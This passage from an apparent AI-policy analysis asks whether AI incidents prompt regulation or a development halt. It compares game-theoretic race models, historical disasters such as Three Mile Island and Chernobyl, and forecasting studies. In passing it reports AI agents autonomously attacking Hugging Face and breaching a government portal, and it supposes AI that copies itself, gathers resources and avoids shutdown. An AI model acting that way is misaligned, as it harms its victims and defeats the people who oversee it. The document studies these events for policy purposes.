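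This result depends on what people learn from the warning shot. Tan considers one that raises *D*, but an incident can also make people think that AI is less likely to be safe. If both countries lower their estimate of π from 80% to 50%, the advantage of deploying first in the first row falls from 6 to zero, because the prize becomes much less likely. The Hugging Face attack was this second kind of evidence, since people learned more from it about how reliably companies control their agents than about how bad a catastrophe would be. So even in Tan's model, such an incident could slow the race, unless each country decided that only its rival was careless.

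Tan argues that a warning shot could still work if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm followed. A fully effective deposit would be twice the damage to each country, which nobody could pay, but Tan expects a smaller one to help. Governments could also agree to share the benefits. In the example with *D* at 50, guaranteeing the follower a third of the value would remove the suicide region.

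The model describes two countries making a final decision, so it is much less relevant to rules within one country. The US government can impose the same delay on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so none of them has to fear that the others will ignore it. Competition with China is therefore a serious argument against a halt by the United States alone, but a weak one against making all American developers test their models and report incidents. Johnson used this argument against emergency regulation of any kind, although his own party's administration had been willing to restrict American models in June, when the rivalry was just as intense.

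### When self-interest could favour a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It argues that states will accept a moratorium out of self-interest if they come to see losing control of superintelligence as harmful enough.

Two states each choose once between racing and pausing for safety. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins has none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is.

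For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with low uncertainty, the formulas give three outcomes:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

In the middle range, diplomacy and verification could decide the outcome. When one state is ahead, a fourth possibility is that the leader pauses and the other races to catch up. The thresholds are very sensitive to the model's assumptions. Doubling its measure of technological uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can then count on winning by racing.

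In this model, a warning shot can work just by frightening people. If it raised *C* from 1 to 2, the two states could agree to stop a race that would otherwise be certain.

The models differ on whether a country lowers the risk of catastrophe by holding back. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival deploys anyway and the risk stays the same. In the other model, under the same assumptions as before, pausing cuts the risk from 15% to about 12% if the rival is racing, and from about 12% to zero if the rival is also pausing. The harm from a catastrophe therefore no longer cancels out when a state compares pausing with racing, and greater harm makes pausing more attractive.

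Each assumption suits a different stage of AI development. Restraint clearly would have reduced risk in 2026, since the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have happened if OpenAI had stopped its tests in June. The moratorium model better fits a period of years with accidents like that one. Tan's assumption would be more realistic if two countries were weeks away from superintelligence and one was sure to deploy it. Supporters of a halt therefore have a reason to want one early, while a country that holds back still makes the world safer.

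In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause is perfectly safe, which helps their case. A state that pauses can also go on to win, so their "moratorium" looks more like extremely careful development than a halt. Their evidence that states already see the cost rising is mixed, and includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence. This may have influenced which trends they emphasised, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

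If Trump believes that the experts are describing "things that won't happen", he puts *C* very low, and both models then predict a race. He is therefore not good evidence for Tan's more disturbing claim, which is about leaders who accept the danger and race anyway. Amodei fits it better, since he takes the danger seriously but opposes a halt partly because of authoritarian rivals.

### The timing objection

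All these explanations depend on the assumption that the political response failed. Those who hold the more conventional view that politics moves slowly can reply that it is too early to tell. By December 5, 2026, only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Laws often take much longer than that. California enacted its companion-chatbot law 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death and a year after his mother sued, even though the sponsors already had a draft and allies. Congress passed its main financial reforms 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, with an election in between. If a federal AI law followed the attack as quickly as California's law followed the lawsuit, it would arrive in the summer of 2027.

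The objection is good enough that nobody can yet claim the attack has failed to produce a law. It is weaker as a defence of the executive branch, which restricted two models in June without waiting for Congress. It also needs a deadline, because without one nobody could ever show that an incident had failed to produce a law. The end of the next Congress, in January 2029, would be a generous deadline.

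A response also becomes less likely with time, because public attention fades and other scandals compete for what is left. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the investigations that lawmakers have promised. As of its November 24 update, the newest entry was a promise by Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker, to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia. In early December, Democrats still also wanted to prevent AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

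### What the next Congress will test

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027, which will let them schedule votes and issue subpoenas. Lori Trahan plans bills on independent testing and company liability, according to Claims Journal. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power over AI developers. Such an agency could run a licensing system, though it could also regulate companies without one.

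Trump will still be able to veto bills. Overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would almost certainly need many Republican votes. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which would give him more to lose by vetoing it. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks a crisis could overcome the president's opposition. He told Reuters that the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate".

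Since control of Congress changes while the president stays the same, 2027 will be a fairly good test of some explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it in 2027 | Evidence against it in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican control of the agenda | Testing or liability bills get the floor votes they were denied in 2026 | Democratic leaders leave the same bills in committee |
| No agreed policy | Democrats unite behind one text and it moves quickly | A finished text with wide support still stalls |
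| Industry lobbying | Drafts lose the provisions that companies opposed | Congress passes those provisions anyway |
| Low salience | Bills on electricity costs pass and frontier bills don't | A frontier bill passes while few voters rank AI first |

A veto would complicate the first row. If Congress passed a testing bill and Trump vetoed it, that would show that Republican leaders in Congress were only one of two obstacles.

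A change in Congress would be a much poorer test of the explanations based on rivalry with China and the economic stake in AI, because it is unlikely to alter either. If China accepted limits on development in a verifiable agreement and American politicians still opposed them, rivalry was probably not their main reason. A long slump in AI shares would similarly test the economic explanation, though it might also make politicians more anxious to protect the industry.

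If a law passes, its text will help show whether the attack contributed. A rule covering models that companies use only internally, like the one that did most of the hacking, would suggest that it did, while a rule on electricity prices would not. For a halt, the most useful evidence would be a recorded vote on the pause that Sanders and Greg Casar have promised to propose. Even if the proposal lost badly, the vote would show how many members of Congress support a halt, which people can now only guess.

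## Historical comparison and expert forecasts: how large an incident would have to be

If the next Congress passes no frontier AI law either, one explanation will be that the incidents of 2026 did too little harm. Past disasters offer mixed support for this explanation. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led only to weak rules on preventing pandemics. The Three Mile Island reactor accident killed nobody, yet it kept new American reactors from running at full power for more than a year.

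### What followed six earlier shocks

| Event | Harm | Main binding result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | None | US law to fund science education | 11 months |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn in West Germany in November 1961 | About 10,000 babies with malformations | US law requiring proof that a drug works before sale | 11 months |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | No immediate deaths, about 140,000 people fled | US pause on reactor licences, then stricter safety rules | Months |
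| Ozone hole, reported in May 1985 | No known deaths | Treaty to cut ozone-depleting chemicals | 28 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | About 30 early deaths, about 326,000 people moved | Treaties on reporting accidents and giving assistance | 5 months |
| COVID-19, from December 2019 | 15–35 million extra deaths | Revised health regulations, then a pandemic agreement | 4½ and 5½ years |

The pause after Three Mile Island is the closest of these measures to a halt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could impose it without a new law because reactors already needed its licence to operate. The public's fear was also partly due to chance, as *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

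Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, is the best precedent for licensing. Few of the victims were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. But Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill that grew out of hearings on prices, and the news from Europe helped it pass. The law's best-known rule required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which had little to do with thalidomide, an effective sedative that harmed unborn children. A disaster can therefore strengthen a licensing system even if the new rule doesn't address the failure that caused the disaster.

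Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, harmed nobody, and a US rear admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". But many Americans worried that the Soviet Union would launch a larger one carrying nuclear warheads. Congress spent more on education and research, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik galvanized the country, but it sped up a race with the Soviet Union. Some people in the industry already see AI events this way. In January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment".

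COVID-19 did far more harm than the other events in the table, but the pandemic agreement has no direct means of enforcement and the United States has not joined it. Governments have also neglected fairly simple precautions, such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new viruses.

### Conditions for an international agreement

A comparison written for people who work on AI governance asks when such events lead to international agreements. It covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. Its author picked events that were well documented, distinct and often cited in debates about AI, and that differed in how much cooperation followed. Five conditions seemed to matter:

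- *An existing institution*: the International Atomic Energy Agency had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and both sides in the Cold War belonged to it.
- *Clear attribution*: scientists could trace Chernobyl's fallout to a Soviet reactor, whereas governments still dispute how COVID-19 began.
- *Harm across borders*: Chernobyl's fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. The damage at Three Mile Island stayed in the United States, and no treaty followed.
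- *Compatible political interests*: the chemical company DuPont dropped its opposition to an ozone treaty once it expected to profit from substitutes.
- *A ready solution*: the UN's environment programme had been preparing for an ozone agreement before anyone reported the hole.

The 2011 Fukushima accident got the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents but produced only a non-binding action plan, which suggests that severity alone does not determine the response.

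The conditions are plausible, but they come from the same cases that illustrate them, so those cases can't test them. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the comparison has only four main cases. Its author calls the result a rough map and warns that the conditions overlap.

AI fell well short of most of these conditions in 2026. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, the harm crossed a border and the cause was clear, but the direct effects were minor. AI had no equivalent of the atomic agency to draft a treaty, and the United States and China had only just agreed to a channel for reporting incidents.

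The nuclear industry's own response to accidents is more encouraging. After Three Mile Island, the American industry set up an institute to inspect plants and compare their safety records. After Chernobyl showed that other countries needed the same oversight, operators copied the model internationally. The audits that six companies accepted in the White House accord could serve a similar purpose after a worse AI incident, but only if the auditors examine the companies rigorously before then.

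### The disasters nobody cites

Any list of famous disasters exaggerates how often disasters change policy, because people are more likely to remember the ones that did. Suppose 10 of 100 disasters lead to a new law, and people later remember nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90. Half of the disasters they remember led to a law, although the true rate is one in ten.

The explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym, in the Soviet Union, five days before Sputnik's launch is a good example of a forgotten accident. It contaminated a large area and forced more than 10,000 people to leave their homes. The Soviet government did not admit it until 1989, and it led to no treaty. AI companies can also keep incidents quiet, so the incidents available for study are probably those that were easiest to notice.

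A list of disasters is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out agreements that governments reached before any major disaster, such as the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty. Historical examples can show that a small event is sometimes enough to produce a law and a huge one sometimes isn't, but they can't give the probability that the next AI incident will produce one.

### What sceptical forecasters said would change their minds

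Another approach is to ask people who doubt the danger what would persuade them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

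The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a near-total and permanent collapse. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups also estimated what the risk would be if a particular event happened by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event (%) | Sceptics: risk if it happens (%) | Concerned: chance of event (%) | Concerned: risk if it happens (%) |
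|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage (short) | 3 | 0.25 | 17 | 32 |
| Two escalating AI disasters (short) | 0.2 | 0.32 | 9 | 37 |
| Two escalating AI disasters (long) | 0.25 | 1.3 | 5 | 17 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown (long) | 1 | 1.0 | 25 | 25 |

In the escalating case, a first disaster kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion in damage, and a second one within three years kills at least 100,000 or does $10 billion in damage. Either a rogue AI or a person using AI could be responsible, provided the harm would not have happened without recent advances in AI. After an hour's thought, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk 13-fold in this case, but only to about one in 77.

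The sceptics could consistently have raised their estimate much more, even from such a low starting point. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.10% chance and the two disasters a 0.25% chance can consistently put the risk of catastrophe after those disasters as high as 40% (0.10 ÷ 0.25). The sceptics stayed far below that, probably because they thought it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone and expected people to react to early harm.

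The last row of the table is the most relevant to plans that depend on a disaster. In the long forecasts, a finding by safety evaluators, with no victims, would move the sceptics almost as far as two disasters. They wanted evidence that an AI could do what the theoretical arguments describe, and a large death toll is only one kind of evidence.

### What these answers can predict about politics

Someone whose estimate of extinction risk rises only slightly may still strongly support regulation. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, thought that a limited incident in which an AI gathered resources and resisted shutdown "could decrease risk if it raised enough of an alarm". A person may therefore keep a low estimate after a disaster because they expect governments to respond well. Blake also argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25%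 chance, so such a sceptic wouldn't need a disaster to support strict rules.

People are also poor at predicting how they will react. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered theirs during the project because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. The forecasts were also unstable. On the two escalating disasters, the concerned group's median fell from 37% to 17% between the short forecast and the long one, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

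Politicians face pressures that the participants did not, such as party leaders, donors and the next election, so the study is weak evidence of how Congress would vote after a disaster. It is better evidence of the advice Congress would get. Even after an AI disaster that killed 100,000 people, thoughtful experts would probably still disagree about the risk of extinction.

### Four AI events against the eight criteria

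In 2026, supporters of a halt proposed criteria that allow a comparison not based on the size of the harm. The grades below are judgements, and hindsight makes it easy to find reasons for them.

| Criterion | Chatbot deaths | GTG-1002 | Mexican breach | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Timely | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Visceral | Pass: children died and parents testified | Fail: few people felt any effect | Fail: stolen records, water supply unaffected | Uncertain: disturbing transcripts, nobody hurt |
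| Sudden | Fail: separate deaths over many months | Uncertain: one announcement, two months late | Fail: weeks of theft, disclosed afterwards | Pass: OpenAI's admission was a clear moment |
| Unexpected | Uncertain: resembled harms blamed on social media | Uncertain: new autonomy, familiar crime | Fail: GTG-1002 came first | Pass: no person had chosen the target |
| Attribution | Pass: families and legislators blamed chatbots | Uncertain: Chinese hackers shared the blame | Uncertain: officials denied the breach | Pass: OpenAI said its agents did it |
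| Backlash | Fail: aimed at products for children | Fail: became a case for AI defence | Fail: led mainly to closed accounts | Uncertain: some called for a slowdown, the victim for wider access |
| Response availability | Pass: drafts from social media campaigns | Fail: no ready rule for developers | Fail: no ready rule for developers | Uncertain: several bills, none agreed |

All four events pass the first criterion because they happened, and the second assuming superintelligence was still far enough away for governments to act. That leaves six criteria for distinguishing between them.

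The chatbot deaths and the Hugging Face attack each meet three of the six criteria, but only the deaths led to new laws within the period. The deaths were more visceral and had a ready response, while the attack was more sudden and surprising. Four events are too few to show which difference mattered, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that California legislators moved quickly because they had a draft bill and allies.

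No event clearly meets the backlash criterion, the one most specific to a halt. Larger incidents like the chatbot deaths or the cyberattacks might only increase demand for child protection and better cyber defences.

### Whether a bigger incident would do more

The political response to AI incidents poorly matched the harm they caused. The theft of hundreds of millions of Mexican records led to no known law, while a model with no known victims helped to prompt an executive order. Jacob Coxon's resignation also harmed nobody but alarmed Congress. It is therefore doubtful that incidents failed to serve as warning shots only because they were too small.

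The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused much greater losses. The destructive software spread from Ukraine and did about $10 billion in damage worldwide, roughly the study's threshold for a single disaster. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and the United States imposed sanctions. Both governments treated the attack as an act by a hostile state, so even losses on that scale did not lead to limits on developing powerful software.

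A good reply is that the AI incidents up to December 2026 were tiny compared with the disasters considered in plans for a halt. Even if small incidents show no link between harm and new laws, nobody has tested whether an AI disaster with 10,000 deaths would lead to a halt. COVID-19 and Fukushima weaken this reply because they show that great harm can fail to produce strong rules, but neither involved a technology that most of the public already thought was moving too fast.

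#### Licensing

The evidence suggests that governments may introduce licensing without a very large disaster. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Congress had been considering a bill since 1933. In June 2026 the US government briefly required export licences for two AI models, although no one had died.

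A reasonable guess is that about a hundred deaths clearly attributed to AI, and perhaps far fewer, could lead to a licensing law if a bill were already written and political leaders were willing to pass it. Without those conditions, thousands of deaths might not be enough. This estimate is rough because drug companies in the 1930s had less political influence than AI companies do now, and no president then thought the country had to beat its rivals at developing drugs.

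#### A halt

A national pause can follow an incident with no deaths if the government already licenses or funds the activity. Three Mile Island is one example. In 2014, after safety lapses involving anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. That pause lasted three years but covered only federally funded work. A country that already licensed frontier AI could presumably stop new training runs in the same way.

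There is no comparable case from which to estimate how many deaths would prompt an international halt. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, a near miss, but the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about nuclear tests for years, and the treaty let them keep testing underground. The ozone treaty led to a near-total phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, partly because companies could sell substitutes. Nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would satisfy governments racing to build it.

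The 2023 forecasts also suggest that even a very large disaster would probably not lead to an enforced international pause. Among concerned participants, the median forecast was 5% for such a pause, lasting at least six months, by 2030, and 17% for the single disaster in the table. Even if a pause could come only after that disaster, these forecasts imply that its chance once the disaster had happened would be at most 5 ÷ 17, or about 29%. This is a very loose upper limit, because the two medians may come from different people and participants spent no more than ten minutes on each answer.

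The same group gave an 80% chance to a US rule requiring tests before AI systems are deployed. This was far above the chance it gave to the disaster, so it evidently expected testing rules to come without a disaster. The sceptics gave such a rule a 10% chance and have been closer so far, though several years remain.

#### Too late to help

Those who expect a large incident to come too late point out that an AI able to kill 100,000 people on its own initiative might already be able to avoid shutdown. Fear would also do little to help politicians understand the problem, so they might adopt the first plausible rule, or slow the most careful developers while others continued.

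This argument is strong for disasters that an AI causes by itself, but weaker for misuse. A terrorist might cause enormous harm with a model far from able to take over, which would leave time to act. But people would have the terrorist to blame, as they had Russia to blame for NotPetya. Supporters of a halt may therefore face a trade-off between a large early disaster that people blame on its human perpetrator and a late one that an AI clearly caused.

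Whether a disaster comes early enough to serve as a warning depends on how fast governments respond. If it came a year before an uncontrollable system, a response as quick as the 1962 drug law would arrive in time, but one as slow as the ozone treaty would not. The Chernobyl treaties took only five months, partly because they required so little of governments, which had to report accidents to their neighbours but could keep building reactors.
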